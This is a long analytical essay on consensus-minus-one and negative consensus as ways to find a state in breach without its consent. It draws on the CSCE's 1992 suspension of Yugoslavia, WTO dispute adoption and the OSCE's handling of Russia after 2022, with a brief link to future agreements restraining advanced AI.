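# Consensus-minus-one and negative consensus: finding a state in breach without its consent

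## How consensus gives an accused state a veto, and two rules that remove it

Consensus-minus-one and negative consensus are decision rules that allow the members of an international body to find a state in breach of its obligations without that state's consent. The parties to many treaties decide by consensus, so one objection defeats a proposal. A state accused of breaking such a treaty is also a party to it, and can therefore block a finding against itself.

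Consensus-minus-one leaves the accused state's objection out of the count. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a Cold War forum that later became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), adopted the rule in 1992 and used it that year to suspend Yugoslavia. Under negative consensus, a proposal passes unless every member objects to it, including the member that brought the complaint. The World Trade Organization (WTO) adopts rulings in trade disputes this way. Anyone who drafts an agreement to restrain advanced AI will also have to deal with the accused state's veto, because the agreement would not mean much unless the states where developers train the most capable systems joined, and those states would then help to judge their own conduct.

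### One objection is enough

The OSCE's *Rules of Procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe* (2006) define consensus as "the absence of any objection expressed by a participating State". Similarly, WTO members have reached consensus if none of those present at the meeting formally objects, as Van den Bossche (2025) explains in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*. A state that wants to block a decision therefore has to send a representative to the meeting, and under the OSCE's rules absence does not count as an objection.

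Unanimity is older and stricter than consensus. It requires a vote, and every member entitled to vote must vote in favour. *The Role of Consensus in GATT/WTO Decision-making* (Footer 1997) traces it to the doctrine that states are sovereign equals and that no international body may impose a decision on them against their will. Treaties differ on the effect of an abstention. UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on trade law, uses "unanimity" for a vote with no votes against, even if some members abstain.

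A state may join a consensus while disliking much of the text, as two UN disarmament officials, Ebo and Prizeman (2026), point out in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. In July 2025, for example, the United States let a UN working group on cybersecurity adopt its final report by consensus and then dissociated itself from four paragraphs. An accused state could in principle let a finding pass and record its disagreement in the same way, but it has little reason to, since a one-sentence formal objection stops the finding.

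Suppose five coastal states sign a treaty that lets each land 10,000 tonnes of cod a year. Port records show that one of them, Varland, landed 16,000. A neighbour proposes a decision that Varland broke its quota, and the chair asks whether anyone objects. Varland's delegate objects, and because the states decide by consensus, that blocks the finding, even though the other four accept the port records and Varland has not disputed any of the figures.

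Often the threat of an objection is enough to stop a decision. *The Consensus Rule* (Schlager 2020), a brief for the US Helsinki Commission, the government body that monitors OSCE commitments, describes chairs who shelve important decisions because a state has threatened to object. Ebo and Prizeman add that other states can "hide behind" the one that breaks consensus, so that opposition looks more isolated than it is. Some states may therefore have stayed quiet because they were relying on Varland to block the finding. Once the accused state's veto is removed and Varland's objection stops counting, they will have to object themselves or let the finding through.

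An objection is a veto, and lets one participant "hold the others to ransom", only where consensus is the sole way to decide. In an ordinary UN committee, as UNCITRAL explains, a member that objects to a consensus brings on a vote, which the majority can win. Drafters could therefore remove the veto by providing for a fallback vote, and many have, but members seldom use it. The conferences that review the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may adopt a text by a two-thirds majority once efforts at consensus have failed and 48 hours have passed, but Ebo and Prizeman report that they have never adopted a decision that way. WTO members may vote on most matters but almost never do. UNCITRAL itself, founded in the 1960s, had held one formal vote by 2007, on whether to reopen a decision about moving its secretariat to Vienna.

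States keep consensus because it gives each of them ownership of the result, protects the minority from decisions it could not accept, and makes states more willing to join. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a research note that its author calls rough, estimates that around 35% of post-war international organisations have a unanimity rule. It finds that small organisations and security bodies are more likely than others to have one.

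Those reasons are strongest when states are making rules. When states apply a rule, the accused state has already agreed to the obligation, and may also have agreed in advance to the procedure for judging it. Schlager uses this argument to defend the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism, under which a group of states can send a mission of inquiry to another state. She writes that consent to the mission is part of the earlier consent to the document that created the mechanism. The argument holds well for a tonnage limit, but it is weaker for an obligation to act "responsibly" or to take "appropriate" precautions, because whoever makes the finding also decides what those words mean, and the accused state can fairly say that it never accepted that meaning.

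### Whose objection counts, and what happens if nobody agrees

The rules can be told apart by whose objection counts and by the default outcome, which is what happens if the members fail to agree on anything. Under plain consensus, every member's objection counts and the default is that nothing happens, both of which suit Varland.

Consensus-minus-one removes only Varland's veto. Any of the other four states can still block a finding by objecting. The OSCE also has a "consensus minus two" rule, which lets its ministers direct two states in a dispute to seek conciliation whether or not those two agree. It has never used this rule.

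Under negative consensus, a finding stands unless all five states object to it. Varland can still object, but the neighbour that brought the case has no reason to join it. A reverse majority rule also passes a proposal by default, but a stated majority is enough to stop it.

| Rule | Whose objection counts | Default outcome | What Varland needs in order to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every member's; under some treaties an abstention also blocks | No finding | Its own vote |
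| Consensus | Every member's | No finding | Its own objection |
| Consensus-minus-one | Every member's except Varland's | No finding | One ally |
| Reverse majority (here three of five) | Every member's, but it takes three to stop the finding | Finding stands | Two allies |
| Negative consensus | Every member's, but it takes all five to stop the finding | Finding stands | All four other states, the complainant included |

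Negative consensus differs from a silence procedure, although under both a proposal passes unless members object. A silence procedure is ordinary consensus conducted in writing. In the OSCE's version, the chair proposes the procedure at a meeting and sets a deadline, and the decision passes unless a state objects or proposes an amendment in writing by then. Any state can also refuse to let the procedure start. Varland could therefore block a decision with a single letter. Under negative consensus, the decision would pass unless every other member objected too.

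If a negative consensus rule says that a finding stands unless the members "decide by consensus" to reject it, the usual definition of consensus applies to the rejection, so the finding is rejected if nobody present objects to rejecting it. The complainant must therefore attend and object, which is little burden for a state that has already brought a case.

### What one ally is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows how far apart the two rules are. Take a body of *n* members and suppose that each member other than the accused state objects with probability *p*, independently of the rest. A consensus-minus-one decision passes only if all *n* − 1 of them stay silent, and the probability of that is

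(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

The OSCE has 57 participating states. If each of the 56 states other than the accused has a 1% chance of objecting, a consensus-minus-one decision passes about 57% of the time. If each has a 5% chance, it passes about 6% of the time. In a body of 15 members, the same 5% chance would let it pass about 49% of the time. For a body of 57 to have a 90% chance of reaching a finding, each member's chance of objecting would have to be below 0.2%, or roughly one such proposal in 500. A body as large as the WTO, with 166 members, would pass about 19% of consensus-minus-one proposals even if each member had only a 1% chance of objecting.

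The weak point of this model is its assumption that states object independently, because allies object together. When negotiators tried to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus in 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria formally objected. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Van den Bossche recounts that India alone refused in February 2024 to let an investment agreement into the WTO's rulebook, and that South Africa and Türkiye joined India in refusing at later meetings.

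Correcting for this can raise or lower the chance that the decision passes. If all 56 states acted as a single bloc with a 5% chance of objecting, the decision would pass 95% of the time. But the objections may instead come from a few committed friends of the accused state. If three of the 56 are certain to object and the rest never do, the average chance of objecting is still about 5%, but the decision never passes. The second case is surely closer to the truth when the accused state is powerful, and Schlager observes that countries can often find at least one ally, "and usually a few more". The average willingness to object is therefore a poor guide to the outcome, which depends on whether the accused state has at least one friend it can count on to object.

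None of this affects negative consensus. The proposal passes whenever the complainant stands by it, so *n* and *p* don't matter. The proposal is hard to block even if the complainant turns against it. Suppose that in a body of 57, the complainant and the accused state both want to stop the proposal, and each of the other 55 members independently has a 95% chance of objecting. All 55 will object, and so block the proposal, only about 6% of the time.

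Because negative consensus requires only that the complainant persist, a false accusation passes as surely as a true one. Varland's neighbour could allege a breach with no port records at all, and the finding would stand. Under consensus-minus-one the other members act as a check, if a clumsy one, because three states have to be willing to let the accusation through. Negative consensus removes that check, so it is tolerable only if someone other than the complainant writes the proposal. In the WTO the proposal is a report by a panel, a small group of independent experts who hear the dispute and determine whether there was a breach. Adoption by the members gives the report legal effect, and negative consensus makes that step close to automatic.

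### Inquiry, finding and penalty

"Automatic" can refer to any of three separate decisions: opening an inquiry, making a finding, or imposing a penalty. In the cod treaty, these are sending auditors to Varland's ports, deciding that Varland broke its quota, and cutting its quota for the following year. A treaty can put each decision under a different rule, and a state that strongly objects to one may have little objection to another.

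An inquiry is usually the easiest of the three to free from the veto, since it commits nobody to a conclusion. In specified circumstances, for example, a limited number of states can start the Moscow Mechanism without a decision of the full membership. *A Contested Consensus Rule* (2022), an article on reform of the OSCE, therefore treats such mechanisms as a different reform from consensus-minus-one. The experts on such a mission can publish what they saw, which may embarrass a government a good deal, but the organisation has not decided anything about the state they visited.

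The WTO's dispute rules likewise list the power to establish a panel separately from the power to adopt its report. Both steps need protection from the veto. If the losing state can block adoption, the panel's report remains only an opinion. A rule of near-automatic adoption has no effect if the accused state can block the panel itself, because there is then no report to adopt.

Penalties are harder to impose without a state's consent than findings of breach, because someone has to carry them out. The members can find Varland in breach over its protest, and the finding requires no further action. But a cut in Varland's quota takes effect only if Varland's own port authorities apply it or the other four states are prepared to turn its boats away. That is why the CSCE's 1992 rule limited the members to political steps outside the territory of the state concerned.

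## The CSCE's 1992 rule and the suspension of Yugoslavia

In January 1992 the CSCE was a diplomatic process that had only just acquired permanent offices. It rested on the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political agreement rather than a treaty. For the first fifteen years, according to *The Consensus Rule*, the participating states used consensus to adopt commitments about good behaviour and to set the date and place of the next meeting. In November 1990 a summit in Paris created a Council of foreign ministers, a Committee of Senior Officials to prepare and carry out the Council's decisions, and a secretariat in Prague. From then on the states also needed consensus to act, for example to send a mission to a country in trouble.

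Yugoslavia was a founding participant, and by 1991 it was breaking up in a war. The CSCE could still agree on some responses by plain consensus, including an arms embargo in September 1991. But in the Committee of Senior Officials, the Yugoslav delegation had long blocked texts about the changing situation in the Balkans. Augustín (2023), in *The Helsinki Process during the CSCE Chairmanship*, a study based on the CSCE's archive in Prague, says this is why the ministers changed the rule. Perry (1998), in *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*, adds the more general reason that governments had begun to worry less about wars between states and more about violence inside them, where the government whose consent the CSCE needs may well be the one at fault.

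The ministers met in Prague on 30 and 31 January. Czechoslovakia was taking over the chair, and its president, Václav Havel, asked them to give CSCE documents the force of treaties, with sanctions for states that broke them. He also wanted an executive body modelled on the UN Security Council. The ministers agreed only to one narrow exception to consensus, which removed the veto of a state in breach. They also admitted ten former Soviet republics, which raised the number of participating states to 48 and gave ten more states the power to block decisions that still required consensus.

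### What paragraph 16 allows

The exception is paragraph 16 of the Prague Document, which appears in the CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992), and it took effect at once.

Either the Council or the Committee of Senior Officials may use the rule. The Committee's inclusion mattered because the Council had to meet only once a year. The Prague Document made the Committee the Council's agent between meetings and required it to meet at least every three months. Officials rather than ministers later took the decisions against Yugoslavia.

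These bodies may act "if necessary in the absence of the consent of the State concerned". Paragraph 16 removes the veto of that state only, and the state could still attend meetings, argue its case and block decisions on unrelated matters.

The violations must be "clear, gross and uncorrected". The natural reading is that the facts must not be seriously in doubt, the breach must be grave, and the state must have had a chance to stop and not taken it. The ministers did not define these words or require a court, panel or mission to certify that a case meets them. The states that want to act therefore also decide whether they are entitled to, and the only safeguard is that they must all agree.

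Paragraph 16 may not cover every kind of breach. It appears under a heading about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its stated purpose is to safeguard them "through peaceful means". A government that had hidden tanks from an arms inspector could argue that the rule did not apply.

The rule allowed only "political declarations or other political steps" that applied outside the territory of the state concerned. The other states could condemn the accused state publicly or disregard its objections, but they could not send observers or soldiers into its territory without its agreement. The paragraph did not change existing CSCE mechanisms, so missions of inquiry under the Moscow Mechanism remained available on their own terms. The ministers left further details of how to apply the rule to a follow-up meeting that opened in Helsinki in March.

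### From a lost veto to an empty seat

Sources disagree about when the CSCE first used the rule. Simic, in *The OSCE and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*, an account of how Yugoslav scholars saw the affair, reports that the CSCE admitted Slovenia, Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina by consensus-minus-one in early 1992, without the Yugoslav delegation's consent. The OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State* counts the suspension as the only use. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as a use of the rule, since admitting a new state is not a response to a violation and paragraph 16 does not obviously cover it. Other states kept their vetoes, and Greece used its veto to delay the admission of Macedonia.

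The first decision against Yugoslavia itself came on 12 May 1992. War had broken out in Bosnia that spring, and the Committee of Senior Officials held an emergency meeting in Helsinki. The officials condemned those responsible for the fighting and criticised Belgrade for its lack of resolve in seeking to end it. They cited "clear, gross and uncorrected violations of CSCE commitments", repeating the words of paragraph 16, and decided that until 30 June the CSCE would act on the crisis "in the absence of the consent of the delegation of Yugoslavia".

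Perry calls this an initial suspension, but it was mild. Yugoslavia kept its seat and could still veto anything unrelated to the crisis. But the officials did stretch the rule. Paragraph 16 reads as if the states would judge each measure as it came up, but the officials decided in advance that no Yugoslav objection about the crisis would count for seven weeks.

The CSCE adopted a second declaration on 20 May, again by consensus-minus-one. According to Simic, the May declarations condemned the Belgrade authorities and the Yugoslav army for "aggression against Bosnia-Herzegovina". This was a full finding of breach, since the other states formally held a member responsible despite its protests. The wording was also stronger than that of the UN Security Council, which, Simic points out, never used "aggression" in its resolutions on the Bosnian war.

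When the May decision expired, the officials were back in Helsinki to prepare a summit of heads of state and government. They suspended Yugoslavia altogether. No representative of "Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro)", as CSCE papers began to call the country, could take part in the summit or in later meetings. The officials agreed to review the suspension by 13 October 1992.

Simic dates the decision to suspend Yugoslavia to 8 July, while Perry gives 10 July in the text and 12 July in a footnote. Perry's dates are too late, because the OSCE's *Helsinki Summit* says that the leaders confirmed the suspension at the summit, which opened on 9 July. The OSCE's *Journal No. 2 of the 15th CSO Meeting, Prague*, from the following month, refers to a decision of 7 July on Bosnia and the rest of the former Yugoslavia. The officials therefore probably took the decision on 7 or 8 July.

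Under the terms Perry sets out, Belgrade's diplomats could not attend or speak at meetings. They still received every CSCE document, kept a pigeonhole for their post and could circulate papers to the other delegations. Yugoslavia also remained bound by its commitments and liable for its dues, which from 1993 were 0.55% of the budget. It paid nothing after 1994, and by August 1998 it owed about 13.3 million Austrian schillings.

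### Why no second state objected

Several other states had doubts about these decisions. The Christian Science Monitor's *CSCE Stalls Over Use of Force in Yugoslavia*, published on 13 July 1992, describes the three-month suspension as a compromise with the United States and Germany, which had wanted Belgrade out until it lived up to CSCE principles. In its statement on the May decision, Belgrade also called that decision a compromise, reached after "long and arduous negotiations", and thanked the states that had tried to prevent its exclusion.

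Neither the newspaper nor Belgrade names the states that held back. Russia is the most likely, since Perry counts it first among Yugoslavia's traditional allies and reports that it later favoured reinstatement. Its arguments in 1992 are hard to recover, partly because, as Perry notes, the official record gives the agreed position of all the states and seldom the views of any one. Russia certainly had the power to stop the declarations and the suspension by itself, but it let them pass.

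The hesitant states probably won concessions in return for not objecting. The May decision covered only the crisis and expired after seven weeks, and the July decision came with a review date. A state can obtain such limits when the others know it could object. An ally can therefore help the accused state under consensus-minus-one without casting a veto, by negotiating a weaker text.

Circumstances also made an objection less attractive than usual. By July a UN embargo against Serbia and Montenegro was in force. Russia could have vetoed it in the Security Council but had let it through, and the embargo hurt Belgrade far more than exclusion from the Helsinki summit would. Opposing the exclusion would have looked odd after that. Russia was also under pressure at the summit itself. *KSZE-Gipfel von Helsinki* (Ogi 2023), a note that the Swiss representative signed after the meeting, records that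 the Baltic states pressed for the rapid and complete withdrawal of Russian troops from their territory. This gave Russia some reason not to isolate itself, though whether it affected Moscow's judgement about Yugoslavia is a guess.

Belgrade's claim to a seat was also in doubt. Slovenia, Croatia and Bosnia had each applied to the CSCE as new states, but Serbia and Montenegro had not applied and kept using the old federation's seat. The other republics disputed their right to do so, and Albania put on record in July that the label "Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro)" did not recognise them as the successor. A state is easier to exclude when its membership is already disputed. The suspension was also easy for the other states because it did not require them to send troops, cut off trade or do anything except leave a seat empty.

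Few accused states will be as friendless as Yugoslavia was that summer, and Russia was not when its own turn came thirty years later.

### Belgrade's protest, and whether its consent in Prague answers it

Yugoslavia took its complaint to the United Nations the day after the first decision. Djoric (1992), in *Letter dated 13 May 1992 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.*, sent the Secretary-General a statement by the foreign ministry in Belgrade, which the UN circulated as document A/46/917. The ministry argued that the "absolute application" of consensus had distinguished the CSCE from other institutions. It said the other states were now violating that principle and turning a forum for dialogue into one "for accusations and punishment". It found it especially painful that this was happening in Helsinki, where in 1975 the participants had chosen Belgrade to host their first follow-up meeting.

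In the same statement, the ministry conceded that the decision complied strictly with the Prague Document, and wrote that because of paragraph 16 Yugoslavia could neither accept the declaration nor prevent its adoption. If the decision did comply, the ministry's complaint has to be about the rules, which the CSCE adopted while Yugoslavia was a participating state.

Yugoslavia must at least have kept silent in Prague. The meeting still required plain consensus, and the states could change that rule only by consensus, so a single Yugoslav objection would have blocked paragraph 16. It is unclear why a delegation that had been blocking texts on the Balkans let through the rule that would end its power to do so. It may have counted on another state to object when the rule was applied.

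Belgrade's only possible defence, that the state that consented in January no longer existed, would have required it to give up its seat. Serbia and Montenegro had since formed a new federation, the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, and a new state might not be bound by the old state's failure to object. But Belgrade claimed the old federation's seat as the continuation of that state, which meant it was also bound by the old federation's consent. In the May statement, it described Yugoslavia as one of the countries that had initiated the CSCE.

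Yugoslavia's consent to the rule therefore answers the complaint that the CSCE had taken away its veto, but it is a weaker justification for the suspension in July. Simic reports the objection that no CSCE document provided for suspension, and that the decision therefore had no legal or political foundation. He adds that some European diplomats and security experts shared the Yugoslav government's view that the CSCE should have kept all its participants together. Paragraph 16 lets the other states act without a state's consent, but it does not mention excluding that state from meetings. A defender of the suspension can reply that "other political steps" is a broad phrase, that Yugoslavia had accepted it, and that excluding a delegation from meetings in Helsinki is plainly a step outside Yugoslav territory. The phrase could mean this, but a government that agrees to "political steps" against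 gross violations has not clearly agreed to lose its say on every subject the organisation discusses, including those unrelated to the violation. Yugoslavia's consent better justifies the May decision, which removed only its veto and only on the crisis.

Consent to a procedure also does not answer a defence on the facts, and Belgrade had one. In another letter of 1992, which the United Nations also circulated, it said it had repeatedly warned of war if others decided Bosnia's future before the three nations living there had negotiated a settlement. It argued that the people who had provoked the war had escaped responsibility, while Serbia and Montenegro were unjustly blamed. Other governments had reason to be sceptical of this defence, but paragraph 16 did not assign anyone to hear it. A CSCE human rights mission had visited Yugoslavia and reported before the Prague meeting, too early to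 settle who was responsible for a war that began in the spring. Officials made the finding of aggression while negotiating a text, and nobody independent of the participating governments had ruled on the matter beforehand.

### The missions end, and the seat stays empty

At the summit that confirmed the suspension, the leaders also adopted a declaration on Yugoslavia at the request of the Bosnian president, Alija Izetbegović. Ogi notes that it provided for permanent observers in Kosovo, Sandjak and Vojvodina, where the CSCE feared that the conflict would spread or that the authorities would mistreat minorities. All three regions were inside Yugoslavia, and paragraph 16 allowed only steps outside the territory of the state concerned. The CSCE therefore had to ask the government it had just suspended to agree to the observers.

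The CSCE had Belgrade's agreement to the missions for a while. They deployed in September 1992, Belgrade signed a memorandum on their work on 28 October, and the two sides extended the mandate once. Belgrade ended it in 1993, according to Simic because the CSCE had still not lifted the suspension. The government may have had other reasons for wanting foreign observers out of Kosovo. But it had tolerated them for months while suspended, so the suspension did not make the missions impossible. It gave Belgrade a grievance, and Belgrade could respond by ending missions the CSCE valued.

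The two sides then spent years disagreeing about who should move first. In the summer of 1993 the Swedish chair of the CSCE told Belgrade that letting the missions return was the basic condition for regaining its seat. Perry describes the same argument in talks in July 1998. The OSCE wanted the missions back before it would consider lifting the suspension, and Belgrade replied that it would admit them once it was a participating state again, like every other state that hosted one. In August Belgrade proposed doing both at the same time, and the OSCE refused.

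The officials had promised a review within three months, and they formally maintained the suspension in September, November and December 1992 and again in August 1993. Perry lists no such decision after that, and the suspension simply continued. Ending it required consensus, so any one state could keep Belgrade out, and Simic expected that Albania or the other former Yugoslav republics might. The need for consensus, which had let Yugoslavia block decisions against it in January 1992, could let a neighbour block its return five years later. The May decision had avoided this problem by expiring on a fixed date unless the states agreed to something further. A promise to hold a review does not have the same effect, because the penalty continues if the review ends without agreement.

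The deadlock ended only after Vojislav Koštunica replaced Slobodan Milošević as president in October 2000. The UN General Assembly admitted the country on 1 November through its *Admission of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia to membership* (2000). RFE/RL reported that Koštunica applied to the OSCE on 6 November and accepted its conditions, including that his country apply as one of several successors to the old federation. The OSCE's *Decision No. 380 Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (2000) is dated 10 November, and its *Special Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2000) records that the states adopted the decision that day, although one OSCE web page dates the return to 7 November.

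The one-sentence decision welcomes the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia "as a participating State" on the basis of its letter and does not mention the suspension. The OSCE (2000) announced the country as its 55th participating state, and the old federation's flag came down at the ceremony in Vienna. Belgrade had returned by giving up the claim to the old seat that it had insisted on in 1992.

### What the finding achieved

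Perry, writing in 1998 during the Kosovo crisis, concludes that the suspension had "achieved little", except perhaps to give the OSCE the moral high ground. It had not significantly changed Belgrade's behaviour, and it meant that delegations were condemning events in Kosovo with Yugoslavia's seat empty. The judgement about Belgrade's behaviour is hard to dispute, but it is also hard to test, because nobody can separate the effect of the suspension from the effects of the UN embargo and the war.

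The rule mostly benefited the CSCE itself. Yugoslavia had previously blocked CSCE texts on the conflict, but within four months of the Prague meeting the CSCE had formally blamed Belgrade for aggression. Supporters of the suspension said that a reinstated Yugoslavia could again obstruct the OSCE's work in the region. Even without Yugoslavia, though, the CSCE still needed wording that 51 governments could accept. The Christian Science Monitor found the summit's declaration weaker than those of the European Community and the G7 because it did not mention military support for the relief effort in Bosnia. Alongside the summit, NATO and the Western European Union, a smaller defence alliance, announced that they would send ships to monitor the UN embargo. The German foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, told reporters that the CSCE's main problems were its size and its consensus rule, even after the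 January change.

The finding gave the CSCE no access to the places where it expected the next violations. In October 1998, while Yugoslavia was still suspended, the OSCE took on a large role in Kosovo, overseeing 2,000 unarmed verifiers. Milošević had agreed to this role with the American envoy Richard Holbrooke, so it again depended on Belgrade's consent.

Perry recommended letting Yugoslavia apply for membership as a new state and, if it obstructed the OSCE's work, invoking consensus-minus-one only on questions about the region. This would have largely restored the arrangement of 12 May 1992, under which Belgrade had to listen to the accusations but could not block them. What happened to the missions strengthens the case for this approach. The May decision had already enabled the other states to make their finding, and Belgrade gave the exclusion they added in July as its reason for sending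 the observers home.

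## When the accused state has an ally: Russia in the OSCE, Poland and Hungary in the EU

The OSCE has not used consensus-minus-one against any state since Yugoslavia in 1992, even after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Friesendorf and Wolff (2022), in *Options for dealing with Russia in the OSCE*, explain that Russia, unlike Yugoslavia, is powerful and has strong allies. The rule also dates from a short period after the Cold War when states were unusually willing to limit their vetoes, and the OSCE's 2006 rules of procedure stress ordinary consensus instead.

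The rule may also be harder to use now because one of the two bodies that could invoke it no longer exists. The Committee of Senior Officials, which suspended Yugoslavia, later became the Senior Council, which the states abolished in 2006, according to a booklet on conflict-prevention procedures by the OSCE (2011). Their ambassadors now meet in a Permanent Council, which paragraph 16 does not mention. An accused state could argue that only the foreign ministers, who normally meet once a year, can still invoke the rule.

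Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, still wanted Russia out of the OSCE. In spring 2022 he wrote on Twitter that if the OSCE had no suitable way to suspend a state, it should create one (Ukrinform, *Kuleba calls for setting up procedure to suspend Russia from OSCE*). He repeated the demand at an OSCE security conference in June. *Ukraine calls for suspending Russia from the OSCE* (Liechtenstein, 2022) reports that he pointed to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that had expelled Russia in March. Russia had also been suspended from the UN Human Rights Council. But both decisions needed only a two-thirds majority, so Russia's friends could be outvoted.

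Ukraine could get Russia suspended from the OSCE only if none of the other 55 states objected, and Belarus, from which Russian troops had entered Ukraine, was certain to object. *The OSCE and the War in Ukraine*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, concludes that Belarus would have blocked a suspension. Bujar Osmani, who chaired the OSCE in 2023, cited the same legal obstacle, according to RBC-Ukraine. He said there was also a political obstacle, because many states regard the OSCE as a forum for countries that disagree.

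It is unclear whether the other states would have suspended Russia without Belarus's veto. Western diplomats told Liechtenstein in June 2022 that there was little support for expulsion, because most states still wanted a place to talk to Moscow. Friesendorf and Wolff warned that Russia might leave and take its allies with it. Because Belarus's veto was enough to prevent a suspension, other governments did not have to say whether they wanted one.

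### Why it does not help to start with Belarus

Suppose the other 55 states want to act against both Russia and Belarus, and each of the two will object to any decision against the other. If they start with Russia, paragraph 16 removes Russia's objection but Belarus's still counts. Starting with Belarus, so that it has no say when they return to Russia, fails too, because Russia's objection counts in a decision on Belarus. The two states are as safe as they would be under plain consensus, even though neither can veto a decision against itself.

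Leaving out two states would solve the problem only if Russia had no other committed ally. In 2022 the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance led by Russia, also included Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. Experts whom Liechtenstein cites expected these governments to oppose expulsion as well. Friesendorf and Wolff note that Armenia relied on Russia to hold back Azerbaijan, and that Tajikistan hosts a Russian base. A government in that position might object even if it disliked the invasion. But SHR Monitor, a news site on the OSCE, reported that only Belarus openly supported Russia's actions at the foreign ministers' meeting in Łódź that December. Some of the others might therefore have kept silent if their objections had been the only ones left.

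### Could both be "the State concerned"?

The exception in paragraph 16 applies to "the State concerned". One could argue that a decision about the invasion concerns Belarus as well as Russia, because Belarus let Russia attack from its territory. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes letting another state use one's territory to attack a third. On that view, Belarus would be a second accused state judging its own conduct, and the reason for ignoring Russia's objection would also apply to Belarus's.

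The wording makes this argument difficult. Paragraph 16 uses the singular throughout, including where it limits the other states to steps outside "the territory of the State concerned". The ministers who adopted it also knew how to write a rule for two states, since less than a year later, in December 1992, the OSCE's *Decision on Peaceful Settlement of Disputes* (1992) gave them a power over "any two participating States". The wording is not conclusive, because a singular noun in a legal text often covers the plural and the later decision had a different purpose. But a government that had agreed to lose its veto when it alone was accused could fairly object to a broader reading.

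A bigger difficulty is deciding which states are concerned. If the members decide by ordinary consensus, Belarus can object to being included. If a majority can decide, it can remove any objecting state's veto by accusing that state of complicity, and consensus-minus-one becomes majority rule. Drafters could limit this by requiring separate evidence against each state, gathered before anyone knows how that state will vote. Belarus might well meet such a test because of the troops on its territory, but Kazakhstan and Armenia would not. The argument therefore doesn't stop an ally that took no part in the breach from blocking the decision.

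### Three ways to get round an ally

Under the "consensus-minus-two" rule, which the ministers adopted in Stockholm in December 1992, two states can be directed to seek conciliation if they have failed to settle a dispute within a reasonable time. The rule has not been used, which Friesendorf and Wolff attribute to its complicated provisions and political disagreement about them.

Directed conciliation would not have solved Ukraine's problem. The rule disregards objections from both parties to the dispute, here Russia and Ukraine, but Belarus could still have blocked the decision. Conciliation also leads to negotiation with third-party help, not to a finding of breach. Ukraine would have had to enter that process on the same footing as the state that had invaded it.

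At the same meeting, the ministers adopted a convention with a stronger procedure, which set up a Court of Conciliation and Arbitration in Geneva. Any party to the convention may bring a dispute with another party before a conciliation commission. If the accused state does not appoint its own conciliator within fifteen days, the court's governing body appoints one. The commission decides by majority. An ally has no chance to object, because the other governments do not vote on whether the case proceeds. But the convention binds only the states that join it, and a commission's job is to help the parties settle.

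#### Approximate consensus

In 1994 the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, proposed replacing consensus with "approximate consensus". According to *The Consensus Rule*, a decision would pass if 90% of the members and of the financial contributors agreed. If the second condition means 90% of contributions, any state that paid more than a tenth of the budget would have a veto. A French Senate report from 1994–95 expressed little enthusiasm for the Assembly's attacks on consensus and pointed out that the OSCE had no means of coercion.

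With 57 members, 52 would have to agree, so six could block a decision. The Russian-led alliance had exactly six OSCE members in 2022, counting Russia. If all six had objected, 51 states (89.5%) would have been left, and a suspension of Russia would have failed by one state. If Russia had been left out of the count, the suspension would have passed, because 51 of the remaining 56 states is 91%. A rule that tolerates a few objections therefore works better if it also excludes the accused state, which would otherwise use up one of the permitted objections.

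Even this calculation is probably generous to the proposal. In 2022, 45 of the 57 OSCE states (79%) supported an expert inquiry into the war. Some of the eleven others besides Russia may have been willing to stay silent but not to sign, so it would matter a good deal whether silence counted as agreement. The states could also adopt approximate consensus only by consensus, and a state that expected to need its veto had good reason to refuse.

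#### The Moscow Mechanism

The 2022 inquiry used the Moscow Mechanism, the only OSCE tool that has produced a result against Russia. A minority of states can use it even if the accused state's allies object. A state with a human rights concern first asks the accused state to invite a mission of experts. If the accused state refuses within ten days, the requesting state needs the support of five other states to send up to three rapporteurs. For a "particularly serious threat", it can skip the request but needs the support of nine other states. To prevent such a mission, the accused state would need at least 47 of the other 56 OSCE states to withhold their support.

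The rapporteurs establish the facts and may suggest solutions. They report within two weeks of the last appointment, and the accused state has another two weeks to reply. Every OSCE state receives the report, which goes on the agenda of the Permanent Council. The states that asked for the mission pay for it. But the Permanent Council needs consensus to decide on any follow-up, so the accused state and its allies regain their vetoes.

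An accused state can also keep the experts out. In 1993 Belgrade refused visas to a mission that the Committee of Senior Officials had ordered, so the mission could not do its work. Turkmenistan failed to appoint the second rapporteur in 2003, so the first worked from Vienna and Warsaw and could not contact anyone living in the country. Belarus did much the same in 2011, after fourteen states asked for an inquiry into its handling of demonstrations. The rapporteur still delivered a report, after interviewing diplomats and non-governmental groups in five cities outside Belarus. Refusing access weakened the evidence but, except in 1993, did not stop the inquiry.

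In 2022 Russia also refused to cooperate, but the experts still found a pattern of Russian forces violating the laws of war. PISM stresses that they had examined both sides' conduct. Russia's refusal probably mattered less than Turkmenistan's, because much of the evidence was in territory Ukraine controlled. Moscow then called the OSCE's human rights mechanisms "outdated and redundant for the most part", although it had used this one itself, against Estonia in 1992 and over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999.

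The report gave governments an independent account of the facts, which the CSCE had lacked when it accused Belgrade of aggression thirty years earlier, but it was not a finding by the organisation. Ministers from most states condemned the invasion at the Łódź meeting, but the consensus rule prevented them from adopting a resolution against it, as The Independent's *European security org faces existential crisis at meeting* describes.

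### Budgets, missions and the chair

A state that loses its veto over a finding of breach still has a veto over the organisation's other business. Schlager expects that states outvoted under a new rule could retaliate by refusing consensus on budgets or appointments. Russia showed in the OSCE how much damage such refusals could do, although it had not been outvoted on a finding.

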